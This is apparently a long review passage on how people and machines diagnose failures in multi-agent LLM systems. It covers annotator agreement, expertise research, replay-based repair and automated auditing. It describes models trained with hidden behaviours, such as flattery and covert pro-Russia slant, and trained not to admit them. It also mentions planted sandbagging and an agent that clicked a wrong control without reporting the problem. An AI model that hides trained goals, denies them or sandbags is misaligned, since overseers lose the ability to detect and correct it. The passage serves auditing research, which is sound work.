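TraceElephant's rule still requires judgement. A language model could correct an earlier mistake by chance at any step, so failure is hardly ever strictly inevitable before the final answer. Annotators have to decide which agents should have caught the mistake, and that again depends on their idea of a correct run.

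Even so, the annotators agreed fairly well before they discussed anything, which suggests that experts who share a rule will often reach the same diagnosis. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view, that every auditor has a different standard that no convention can override. Agreement was higher on agents than on steps, which is unsurprising because a run has far fewer agents than steps. The alpha values call for some caution because alpha can only be calculated from runs that more than one person labelled. The researchers say they split the runs evenly between the three annotators in the first round, but they don't state how many runs had such overlap.

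Other researchers break ties differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps in one run may pass the counterfactual test. The automated method in *DeFA* (2026) compares qualifying steps by how directly each explains the failure and how good the evidence for it is. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still assumes that one early decision is to blame, but concedes that step labels are "often ambiguous".

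### Second readings of Who&When

Researchers who went back to Who&When's runs found several kinds of disagreement, and only some of them support the idea of multiple correct diagnoses.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the runs on GAIA questions and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own errors. In five, two agents shared responsibility. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs belong to more than one group.)

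One of the runs contains four attempts, each of which failed in a different way. The browsing agent looked for a page by scrolling in the first attempt and by using a calendar in the second. There, the orchestrator told it to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, so both agents were at fault. It's hard to see why one step in one attempt should count as the cause of the whole failure.

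The seven runs with no clear error at the labelled step are weaker evidence that one failure can have several correct diagnoses, because some of those labels may be wrong. However, Ma and colleagues offer only another opinion and had no independent answer to check it against.

Models also scored lower on the runs with uncertain labels. GPT-4o chose the labelled step in 44% of the 15 runs whose labels Ma and colleagues trusted and in 24% of the 14 whose labels they didn't. For GPT-5, the figures were 53% and 7%. The models may have been marked wrong for reasonable alternative answers, but the runs with uncertain labels may also be harder, and the samples are tiny.

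Wang and colleagues' language-model annotator traced each failure to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. In 88 Who&When runs, it chose the same step as the human experts 40 times, an earlier step 37 times and a later one 11 times. Most of the earlier choices fit the view that both answers are right. Typically, a plan or list of facts already contained a false assumption and the step the experts labelled acted on it, so an auditor can reasonably name either step.

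Wang and colleagues also checked the 11 later choices by hand, and these are different. In most of them, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents repaired it and another fault caused the failure. If that reading is correct, the human label in those cases is wrong under any sensible definition of a cause.

Wang and colleagues also searched the raw text of all 184 runs for crashes, which required no judgement about causes. In 26 of Magentic-One's 58 runs, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the experimenters' software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Who&When's annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. These labels may still be correct, because that agent may have sent the run off course long before the crash. But the annotators had to name an agent,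 so they could not record the filter as a cause, and an engineer who relied on the labels would not learn that it had ended the run.

Missing information can also make a failure look as if it has several correct diagnoses. Who&When's logs show the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. The TraceElephant researchers estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from these logs. In one case, they re-ran the system to recover the missing inputs, which largely resolved the ambiguity. The original log was compatible with several diagnoses, but that doesn't mean more than one was correct.

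### Asking experts for every faulty step

The most direct test of this view is MP-Bench, a benchmark that *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduced in March 2026. Three experts judged every step of 289 recorded runs rather than looking for a single cause of each failure. Of these runs, 169 came from Magentic-One and averaged 33 steps, and 120 came from CaptainAgent and averaged 8.

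The researchers recruited the experts on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Candidates first explained failure attribution in their own words and described how they would label a run. They then labelled several test runs, which the researchers checked for correctness, consistency and clear reasoning. The three who passed had five, seven and more than ten years of experience in AI. They worked independently, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidance about which perspective to take. For each step they judged faulty, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. The whole job took about 346 hours.

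Of the steps flagged by at least one of the three experts, 56.1% were flagged by only one, 27.8% by two, and 16.2% by all three. So when one expert flagged a step, there was about a 48% chance that any given colleague had flagged it too.

The researchers think this happened because experts have different strategies in mind. In their example, one analyst expects the system to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Suppose a user asks how many of ten museums open on Mondays. The orchestrator gives the job to a coding agent, whose script uses opening hours from the model's memory. The hours for two museums are out of date, so the answer is wrong. The web-first analyst flags the orchestrator's instruction, because the orchestrator should have sent the browsing agent to the museums' websites. The code-first analyst accepts that instruction and flags the script, because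 it should have downloaded the current hours. Either change would have produced the right answer, and the analysts agree on every fact about the run.

Rather than force the experts to settle such differences, the researchers rank each flagged step by the share of experts who flagged it. They illustrate this with a run of four steps:

| Step | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
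| 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | 100% |
| 3 | Flagged | | Flagged | 67% |
| 2 | | Flagged | | 33% |
| 4 | | | Flagged | 33% |

The MP-Bench paper advises developers to first fix the steps that all experts consider faulty, and to give lower priority to those that only some do. This helps when a team has more reported faults than it has time to fix, and it keeps minority opinions that a single label would discard. However, consensus measures how many experts noticed and objected to a step, not how much harm the step did. A subtle error that only the most careful expert catches goes to the bottom of the list, even if it ruined the run. The ranking is also coarse with only three experts, and more than half of MP-Bench's flagged steps share the lowest level.

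### Other explanations for the low overlap

MP-Bench's design rules out some explanations for the low overlap between experts. They worked independently, so they didn't influence each other, and nobody had told them to adopt different viewpoints. The screening makes it unlikely that any of them misunderstood the task completely. But loose instructions, different thresholds or carelessness could still have produced the low overlap.

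The instructions were quite loose. The researchers describe the labels as marking "failure-inducing" steps, but the experts were asked to mark each action as correct or incorrect. An incorrect action, such as a clumsy search that still finds the right page, may not contribute to the failure. The guide also included a warning that a run's final answer might be correct, in which case the run may not have failed.

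The experts also had to flag every occurrence of the same type of failure, so one disagreement could count many times. If a browsing agent scrolls down a page ten times and only one expert thinks it should have used the search box, that disagreement adds ten steps to the 56.1%. A rule can narrow this kind of gap. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), where annotators also marked sets of steps, every repeat of a search that has already failed counts as a fault.

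Thresholds could matter even more. Three experts could agree perfectly about how bad each step is but differ in how bad a step must be before they flag it. The most lenient would flag only the worst steps, the next would flag those and some more, and the strictest would flag all of those and more. If their lists contained 16.2%, 44% and 100% of the steps that anyone flagged, they would reproduce MP-Bench's results even though all three experts had the same idea of a correct run.

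This extreme version probably isn't true. If it were, the strictest and most lenient experts would disagree on about 84% of the flagged steps, but the researchers report that disagreement between pairs of experts reached only about 60%. This assumes the 60% is also a share of flagged steps, which seems likely. Smaller differences in strictness, or experts who were strict on some runs and lenient on others, would still fit the figures.

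Carelessness is also hard to rule out. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a Magentic-One run, or less than a minute per step, and some steps involve long web pages. If every fault were equally visible and each expert overlooked half of them at random, all three would flag about 14% of the flagged steps, two would flag 43% and one would flag 43%. In MP-Bench, more than 43% of the flagged steps have a single flag, so some steps must have been harder to notice or easier to dispute than others. But oversight alone could explain why so few flags were unanimous. The researchers report no test in which an expert labelled the same run twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement would also appear between two attempts by the same expert.

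The researchers also had GPT-5.1 diagnose the same runs several times, and its answers differed from each other much as the experts' did. They argue that this supports the view that a failure can have several valid diagnoses. However, they used a setting that makes the model's output vary randomly, so the result shows at least as clearly that noise can produce the same pattern. Their comparison of different models supports their case better. Different models' diagnoses varied considerably more than GPT-5.1's repeated diagnoses did, as one would expect if each model applied its own standard for a correct run.

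The experts' written explanations could settle much of this. If two experts recommended incompatible strategies for the same run, that would be good evidence of different perspectives. But the researchers used a language model to merge the explanations for each step into one summary, and they don't report how many disagreements came from different strategies. A simple follow-up would be to show each expert the steps that only a colleague had flagged and ask whether they had missed the problem, thought it too minor to flag, or considered the action acceptable. Only the last answer would support the claim that both diagnoses are correct.

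### Why the studies' figures cannot be ranked

The expert agreement figures in TraceElephant and MP-Bench measure different things, so they don't show that experts agree fairly well in the first and badly in the second.

| Dataset | What each expert provided | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | One agent and one step per run | Share of labels that the expert doubted | 15–30% |
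| TraceElephant | One agent and one step per run | Agreement on that answer, corrected for chance | Alpha of 0.72 and 0.64 |
| MP-Bench | A judgement on every step | Share of flagged steps that all three experts flagged | 16.2% |

Asking for every faulty step usually produces less overlap than asking for one. In the four-step illustration, the experts were unanimous on only one of the four flagged steps, or 25%. If the researchers had asked each expert for the single worst step, all three might have said step 1, and agreement would have been 100% with no change in their opinions. Asking for one answer leaves out what the experts think about the rest of the run, including the borderline steps on which people differ most.

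The effect can reverse when a run has two equally serious faults. Experts who can name only one fault may split evenly between the two and appear to disagree completely, even though each would have named both if allowed.

MP-Bench's figure also excludes the steps that no expert flagged, on which the experts all agreed. The 289 runs contain roughly 6,500 steps. If the experts between them flagged a fifth of these, the reported split would give a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.41, and if they flagged two fifths, about 0.33. Both values are still lower than TraceElephant's alphas, but they indicate much less disagreement than 16.2% suggests.

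Even two studies that ask for one step per run may not be comparable. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models each named one root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs, and all three agreed in 766 (51%). That is far higher than 16.2%, but it counts runs rather than steps, is not corrected for chance, and measures agreement between models. To find out whether experts disagree more when they can name several causes, researchers would have to give the same experts the same runs and vary only the question.

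## The case that auditors lack the conditions in which expertise forms

Vague definitions and multiple causes could both explain why auditors disagree, but both explanations assume that experienced auditors are skilled. A more sceptical view is that most auditors have never had the chance to acquire the skill. Experience improves some kinds of judgement but only makes people more confident in others. If diagnosing AI failures is of the second kind, an auditor could practise for years without becoming more accurate.

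The best-known statement of the psychology behind this view is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions are often excellent. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert.

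### What expertise needs

Following the psychologist Herbert Simon, Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This works only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning observable features with a stable relationship to what the expert is trying to judge. The expert must also have had the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

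A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, so it makes sense to trust an experienced fire commander who wants everyone out. A share price already reflects what the public knows about a company, so a trader has no such signs to learn, even over a long career. Signs can be valid even when they leave the outcome uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at choosing bets with practice.

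People in one profession can meet these conditions for some tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Financial auditors, one of their examples, may be good at checking "hard" data such as the money customers owe but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that in many accounting tasks experience alone is unlikely to produce expert performance, and that competition does little to guarantee it. This is a reason to doubt that AI auditing will mature simply by copying financial auditing.

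In *Competence in experts* (1992), James Shanteau suggested that researchers disagreed about how well experts perform because they had studied different tasks. Those who found experts impressive had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same, while those who found them poor had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge behaviour. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

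The table lists some of the task features he identified. Shanteau didn't write about AI auditing, so the last column is an inference.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Diagnosing AI failures |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It changes | A trace is fixed, but the systems change |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | Mostly behaviour |
| The task repeats | Each case is unique | Some failures recur and others are new |
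| They can break the problem into parts | They can't | Often possible with a full trace |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is | Available for dates and sums, less so for explanations |
| They get feedback | They don't | They seldom learn the true cause |

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied Shanteau's criteria to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. They expected experts to forecast badly, mainly because forecasters get almost no feedback. (According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, their supporting data contained a spreadsheet error, which they accept.) Auditors are better placed than those forecasters because the systems they study exist and someone can usually run them again. AI auditing therefore seems to meet some of these criteria but not others.

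### When feedback misleads

Bad feedback can be worse than none. In the early 20th century, a New York doctor was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared, by feeling patients' tongues. He was always right because he didn't wash his hands and was infecting them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is accurate and plentiful.

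*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error. It is wicked if they differ systematically, in which case more experience may not help.

The refund agent shows how an auditor could learn the wrong lesson from accurate records. The agent swaps the day and the month when it reads dates. It refuses to refund a parcel that arrived on 3 April because it reads the date as 4 March, and the customer complains. When a parcel arrives on 4 March, the database records the date as "04/03/2026", which the agent reads as 3 April. On 20 April the agent refunds that parcel even though it arrived 47 days earlier, and the customer doesn't complain. An auditor who sees only complaints sees only the wrongful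 refusals. They could reasonably conclude that the shop's instructions make the agent more likely to refuse, and a hundred more complaints would strengthen this mistaken belief.

### Confidence as a guide

Kahneman and Klein give reason to doubt that auditors know when they are guessing. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted, and he named it the illusion of validity.

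The two psychologists' explanation is that people can't tell whether an intuition came from skill or from a rough mental shortcut. People's confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, so they tend to be too sure when it is both flimsy and repetitive.

Traces from AI systems are often repetitive in this way. In the two-agent refund system, the first agent's reasoning text, its message and the second agent's calculation might all give 4 March as the delivery date. An auditor who believes that the model defaults to American dates seems to have three pieces of evidence, but the second and third are copied from the first. All three would look the same if the first agent had misread the date for another reason, such as an example in its instructions that put the month first.

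Who&When's annotators marked the labels they doubted. Those marks would help an engineer decide which labels to check if the doubted labels were also the wrong ones. Nobody can tell whether they were, because there are no known causes to compare the labels with.

### The evaluator effect

Usability testing closely parallels AI auditing, and researchers have measured it for decades. Evaluators watch people use software and list the problems they run into, much as AI auditors search a record of behaviour for places where something went wrong. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators individually analysed the same four videotaped sessions and found 93 different problems between them. Only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems, but only 41% of those appeared on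 all four lists.

Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of three common methods and found the same pattern among novice and experienced evaluators, on simple and complex systems. They measured it with any-two agreement. If $P_i$ is the list of problems that evaluator $i$ found, agreement between two evaluators is

$$\frac{|P_i \cap P_j|}{|P_i \cup P_j|},$$

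the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either, and the final figure is the average over all pairs. If one evaluator lists ten problems, another lists eight and six are on both lists, they agree on 6 out of 12, or 50%. Across the studies, the average ranged from 5% to 65%. Cohen's kappa wouldn't work here because it also counts the problems that both evaluators missed, and nobody knows how many there are.

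The lowest agreement figures probably exaggerate how much evaluators differ. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, a review by a user-experience research firm, puts the lowest average at 4%, but notes that the studies differed in whether evaluators watched the same participants, set the same tasks or covered the same parts of the product. Two evaluators who watch different people will list different problems even if their judgement is identical. Only one study explained its method for judging whether two descriptions referred to the same problem.

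MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports average agreement of 59% when researchers controlled the conditions. This is the best evidence against the sceptical view in this field, though it rests on nine data points. Three of them come from one paper that had two evaluators per product and five videos in total, which left little room for disagreement.

Any-two agreement can also be calculated for MP-Bench. For every 100 steps that at least one of its three experts flagged, an average pair of experts both flagged about 25, and at least one of the two flagged about 81, so any-two agreement is roughly 31%. The figures from Jacobsen and colleagues imply between 36% and 48%. Experts marking faulty steps in AI runs therefore seem to overlap somewhat less than evaluators watching people use software, and much less than the controlled average. The comparison is rough because MP-Bench counts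 every repeat of a fault, while a usability list normally has one entry per problem.

All these figures measure agreement, mostly about which problems exist rather than what caused them. Still, experienced evaluators in a much older field produced markedly different lists of problems, so there is little reason to assume that AI auditors will come to agree just by doing more audits.

### Whether the cues last

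Applying Kahneman and Klein's conditions to AI auditing is again an inference, and whether auditors have valid cues depends on the cue. Some cues are valid as a matter of logic. If a trace shows a database returning 3 April and the agent then counting 47 days to 20 April, when the gap is 17, something went wrong between those two lines. The same reasoning will apply to any future model whose trace auditors can read.

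Other cues apply only to a particular model. An auditor might learn that when one model repeats a step three times, it has usually lost track of an earlier instruction. That cue could be valid until the developer replaces the model a few months later. The new model might repeat steps because its training rewarded double-checking. The auditor would then keep giving a diagnosis that is no longer right, much as users can keep outdated expectations after an update.

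A changing environment isn't necessarily wicked, since people can learn regular changes, such as the seasons, from experience, as Hogarth and colleagues point out. If each new generation of models lost certain failures and gained others in a predictable order, auditors could learn that order too. But unlike the seasons, which follow the same order every year, the pattern may not last, because developers may change how they build models after an auditor has seen only a few generations.

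Finding where a run went wrong depends more on logical cues, while explaining why depends more on knowing the model's habits. AI auditors may therefore have fractionated expertise, meaning they could be dependable at locating an error but poor at explaining it. That would be a problem for clients who pay mainly for the explanation.

### Whether auditors learn the true cause

Feedback is the condition that auditing meets least well. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that feedback must be immediate and accurate, and that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. MP-Bench's three experts each spent about 115 hours labelling runs, but they had no record of the true causes to check each diagnosis against.

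Calibration rounds do provide quick, clear feedback, but it comes from other auditors. MAST's annotators found out whether their colleagues had chosen the same label, which couldn't have helped them correct a mistake they all shared.

Auditors outside research sometimes learn whether a repair worked. This is better evidence, but it can mislead in the same way as the doctor's diagnoses. Suppose the refund agent misreads a particular date in one run out of five, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An auditor wrongly blames the shop's instructions, an engineer rewrites them, and they run the case again. Even if the new instructions make no difference, the agent has an 80% chance of reading the date correctly, and the auditor will probably count that as a success. If the repair is useless, the chance that every rerun is correct doesn't fall below 5% until the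 14th run.

Companies also tend to change several things at once after a serious failure. If the shop rewrites the instructions, adds a date format and switches to a newer model in the same week, the refusals may stop without anyone, including the auditor, learning which change stopped them.

### Whether practice resembles later cases

Even an auditor with good feedback would be learning from past systems. Hogarth and colleagues note that people tend to assume what they learned still applies, partly because it is hard to work out how to correct for a mismatch. They give the example of a personnel manager whose entrance test worked well in earlier years and who doesn't realise that the local university has since lowered its standards. An auditor whose experience is with single-agent systems may be in a similar position when a client moves to a multi-agent one.

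How well the auditor copes may depend on the kind of expertise they have. In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why a procedure works and can adapt it when circumstances change. An auditor with routine expertise might have learned to look for an ambiguous tool result just before the refusal. In the two-agent version, the agent that refuses the refund has no tool results, so this search would find nothing. An auditor with adaptive expertise would know that the search worked because it traced the date to its source, and would ask where the second agent got the date.

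Hatano and Inagaki thought adaptive expertise was more likely to develop when people met varied cases, could experiment without much penalty for failing, and worked among others who valued understanding. A firm that audits many different systems gives its auditors varied cases, but fixed checklists and tight deadlines would probably discourage both experimentation and an emphasis on understanding.

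### Skill in other difficult fields

Klein's half of the 2009 paper is the natural reply to the sceptics. Firefighting is dangerous and fast, and no two fires are the same, but commanders with more than a decade of experience usually thought of a workable plan straight away. They checked it for problems by imagining carrying it out, rather than comparing it with alternatives. Klein's research shows that a task can look chaotic to outsiders and still contain cues that people learn.

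His other main example may be more useful to auditors. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and drew up a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. Interviewing the best AI auditors in the same way could reveal what they look for, and a codebook could then include cues that predict causes as well as definitions that people agree on.

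A few of the nurses' cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so someone trained only on adult wards could have taken them as evidence against infection. The example supports the idea that people can acquire diagnostic skill, but also the worry that the skill is limited to the kind of patient, or system, they learned it on.

People in both professions also learn whether they were right, because they see whether the building collapses or what the blood test shows. Auditors lack this advantage. Most research of Klein's kind still identifies experts by asking their colleagues, provided some objective sign of success supports the reputation. In a field where nobody learns the true cause, a reputation might rest only on agreement among colleagues.

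Engineers can give auditors the feedback they lack by planting known flaws in models. An auditor can then diagnose a flaw and find out within minutes whether the diagnosis was right. Researchers have already hidden deliberate underperformance in models for auditors to find. Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments of this sort on purpose. In their experiments, people who experienced simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), the engineer Marc Brooker similarly urges his colleagues to build kind computer systems.

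Practice on planted faults will help auditors only with real failures that resemble them. A model trained to misread dates might do so every time, while a natural fault might appear only with certain customers or in long conversations. Training programmes could cover a wider range of failures by using faults planted by several teams and adding real failures whose causes later became clear. They could then test auditors on a system that nobody had used in training.

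No programme could cover every situation an auditor might face. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the steel had unexpectedly lost its heat shielding, which their experience had given them no chance to learn about. But Klein found that real experts are often good at noticing when a case is unfamiliar, even though people are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. An auditor's warning that a system behaves like nothing they have seen before may therefore deserve more trust than the diagnosis that follows it.

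## The case for testing diagnoses by experiment and by machine

Auditors seldom learn the true cause of a failure, but they could often find it by experiment. On this view, a diagnosis is only a hypothesis until someone changes the suspected cause and checks whether the failure goes away. If two auditors disagree about whether an ambiguous date or a harsh instruction made the refund agent refuse, the shop can change each one and see whether the agent still refuses. Supporters add that machines can propose and test diagnoses on far more failures than people could read.

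Programmers have always debugged ordinary software this way, which works because the same input usually produces the same result. Language models vary from run to run, so the test must be repeated many times. Suppose the refund agent misreads the date in one run out of five. The shop restores the run to the moment when the database replies and lets the agent continue 40 times with the original "03/04/2026" and 40 times with "3 April 2026". If the agent refuses the refund 8 times with the old format and never with the new one, the shop has good evidence that the format matters, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. To test the other auditor's explanation, the shop could then keep the old format and soften the instructions.

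This only works if everything before the change is the same each time. If the shop restarted the agent from the beginning, the agent might query the database differently, and nobody could tell whether the new format or the different query had changed the result.

### Replaying a run up to a chosen point

*Repair or Resample?*, published in August 2026, introduces a program called SymTrace that holds the early part of a run fixed. While a multi-agent system works on a task, SymTrace records every request to a model or tool, every reply, and their order. To replay the run, it restarts the system with the same task and settings and compares each request an agent makes with the record. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded reply without contacting the model or tool; otherwise it stops the replay. At a chosen step, it adds an instruction to the agent's request, for example to resolve an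 error before carrying on. From then on, the models and tools respond live until the run ends.

A recorded reply doesn't recreate what a tool did in the outside world. If the refund agent had already marked an order as returned, the replay would repeat the confirmation message, but the database might not contain the change. Engineers therefore have to reset or restore any outside system that the rest of the run depends on.

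Three multi-agent systems each attempted 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Restarting a failed run from scratch reproduced the same failure 68.0% of the time, while replaying it up to the failed step and then continuing reproduced it 80.8% of the time. The improvement is modest, probably because only two or three steps came before the failed one in 71% of cases, which left little to replay. When the replay covered at least nine steps, it reproduced the failure about 26 percentage points more often than restarting did.

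Restarting also turned successes into failures. The researchers repeated each of 54 successful runs three times, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed, even though the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, was set to zero. With this much variation, a success after a restart is very weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

### How people labelled the same failures

Three human annotators with software-engineering backgrounds also diagnosed all 536 failures, working independently after practising on example cases. For each failure, they chose every symptom that applied from four categories condensed from MAST's list, named one as the main category, and picked the earliest step where an error was both fixable and connected to the failure.

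Fleiss' kappa for the main category was 0.62. All three annotators chose the same step in 73.9% of failures, and at least two did in 95.9%. This agreement on the step is high for the field, but so many of the steps came near the start of the run that an annotator who habitually picked early ones would often have matched the others. All three gave identical complete answers, including every category, in only 39.2% of failures.

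A fourth annotator then read each trace and the three answers, and made the final decision. The final set of categories differed from the first three annotators' pooled choices in 21.1% of failures. All three had given the same complete answer in 210 cases, and the fourth annotator changed 23 of those. Nobody knows who was right in those 23 cases, but if each has one correct answer, either the fourth annotator or all three of the others were wrong.

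Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Pairs of annotators agreed on the main category 89.9% of the time. With agreement that high, kappa could be as low as 0.62 only if about 85% of their labels went to a single category, but no category has more than 38% of the final labels. To produce that change, the reviewer would have had to overturn a unanimous choice of main category in nearly 200 cases, yet according to the paper's counts, the final answer differed from all three original answers in only 100. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, so the 0.62 deserves some caution.

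### What the repairs showed

An automated detector, rather than the human labels, chose where to intervene in the main repair experiment. After each step, fixed rules checked for signs of the four symptoms, such as a repeated search or an answer given after a tool had failed. When a rule found a sign, a language model confirmed or rejected the symptom. SymTrace targeted the first step that scored above a threshold. It replayed the run up to that step, gave the agent the evidence, and asked it to reconsider. The detector had no access to the correct answer.

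| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom-guided instruction at the flagged step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Full rerun with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with advice to check the failed answer | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| General instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| General instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

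The guided method had the highest repair rates in all three systems, between 16% and 25%, even though it had one attempt and the reruns had three. The two kinds of rerun with feedback did no better than rerunning without it. Their agents saw only the failed answer, not the trace, so they had to guess what had gone wrong.

The most important control is the random-step one, which gave the agent the same chance to continue from a fixed point. It repaired about 20 failures, compared with 108 for the guided method, so luck can't explain most of the difference. But the guided method differed from the control in both where it intervened and what it told the agent, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Giving the general instruction at the flagged step would show how much the choice of step contributed.

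The experiment also didn't test whether the human diagnoses were accurate. The researchers replayed runs up to the steps that people had chosen, but only to see whether the same failure would recur. Applying the repair that each human diagnosis implied would have tested the diagnoses directly.

A successful repair also does not prove that the change removed the only cause, or even a cause. In the two-agent refund system, either correcting the first agent's date or telling the second agent to check with the customer would fix the failure, so an experiment can support several diagnoses of the same failure. The researchers state that a flagged step need not be the only root cause.

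Sometimes the outcome improves while the fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system failed because the pages it had read didn't contain the weather records. On a full rerun, it still lacked the records but answered 30% and said it was relying on general historical patterns. The answer was correct, so the benchmark counted the failure as repaired.

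A failed repair is even harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues' DoVer system tests each suspected error by making a change meant to fix it, but it could alter only the orchestrator's messages. If the agents lacked a tool for reading a certain kind of file, a better message wouldn't help, even if the diagnosis named the right step. An agent may also ignore the new instruction. DoVer uses a language model to judge whether the agents carried out each change, and that model can be wrong.

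Made-up numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose an auditor's diagnosis has an even chance of being right, a repair based on a right diagnosis works half the time, and one based on a wrong diagnosis works 4% of the time, which is close to the rate for random steps. After one attempt, the probability that the diagnosis is right becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.04} \approx 0.93 \text{ if the repair works}, \qquad \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.96} \approx 0.34 \text{ if it fails}.$$

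A success would be quite convincing, while a failure would leave about a one in three chance that the auditor was right all along.

### An automated auditor and hidden behaviours

Repair tests need a suspected cause to start from, and researchers have begun to build machines that look for one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such a machine on models with known flaws. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some copies always flatter the user, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour using either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it, which produced 56 models in total.

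The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target as a person would, and usually had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Unlike an auditor diagnosing a failed run, the agent had no failure to start from and had to discover that something was wrong.

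Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each investigation 16 times with 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000. People couldn't do this, because once they have learned what is wrong with a model, they can't investigate it again without already knowing the answer.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used a second model to write varied opening lines, which the target continued as raw text. Outside the usual chat format, the target was more likely to reveal what it had learned in training. When the agent had to write the opening lines itself, the technique gave no improvement. Tools that read the target's internals helped with some behaviours but did worse overall than the best text-based tools.

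Several tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone failed to help the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons. First, the agent often didn't use the tools. It never used the simple text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Second, tools distracted it. One tool provided summaries of conversations in which another program had probed the target, and agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often and spent much of that effort following up the summaries' suggestions. Third, agents misinterpreted good evidence. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the summaries described this directly, but agents diagnosed sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

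Human auditors could easily make the same mistake, since they can notice a pattern without knowing what it is a pattern of. The researchers conclude that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than coming up with the right one. If so, experiments will speed up the checking more than the search for the right hypothesis.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the flaw was put into the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Most tools made the agent do worse on the hardest group. The researchers don't know which group's flaws are more like those that arise by accident in real systems. They also expect more capable agents to use the tools better, so 58% is a poor estimate of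 how well a stronger agent could do.

### Language models as annotators

Machines can also label failures just by reading traces, which takes fewer resources than testing the diagnoses. MAST's language-model annotator does this, and it agreed with MAST's experts at a kappa of 0.77. Models agree with each other much less on some tasks.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash independently label failures in recorded runs of text games, household tasks, shopping and travel planning. The models' agreement on the type of failure, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the six tasks. These figures probably overstate the agreement, because they cover only failures that both models considered important and placed in roughly the same part of the run. Both models also started from the same rule-generated draft. A human expert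 settled their conflicts over the important failures.

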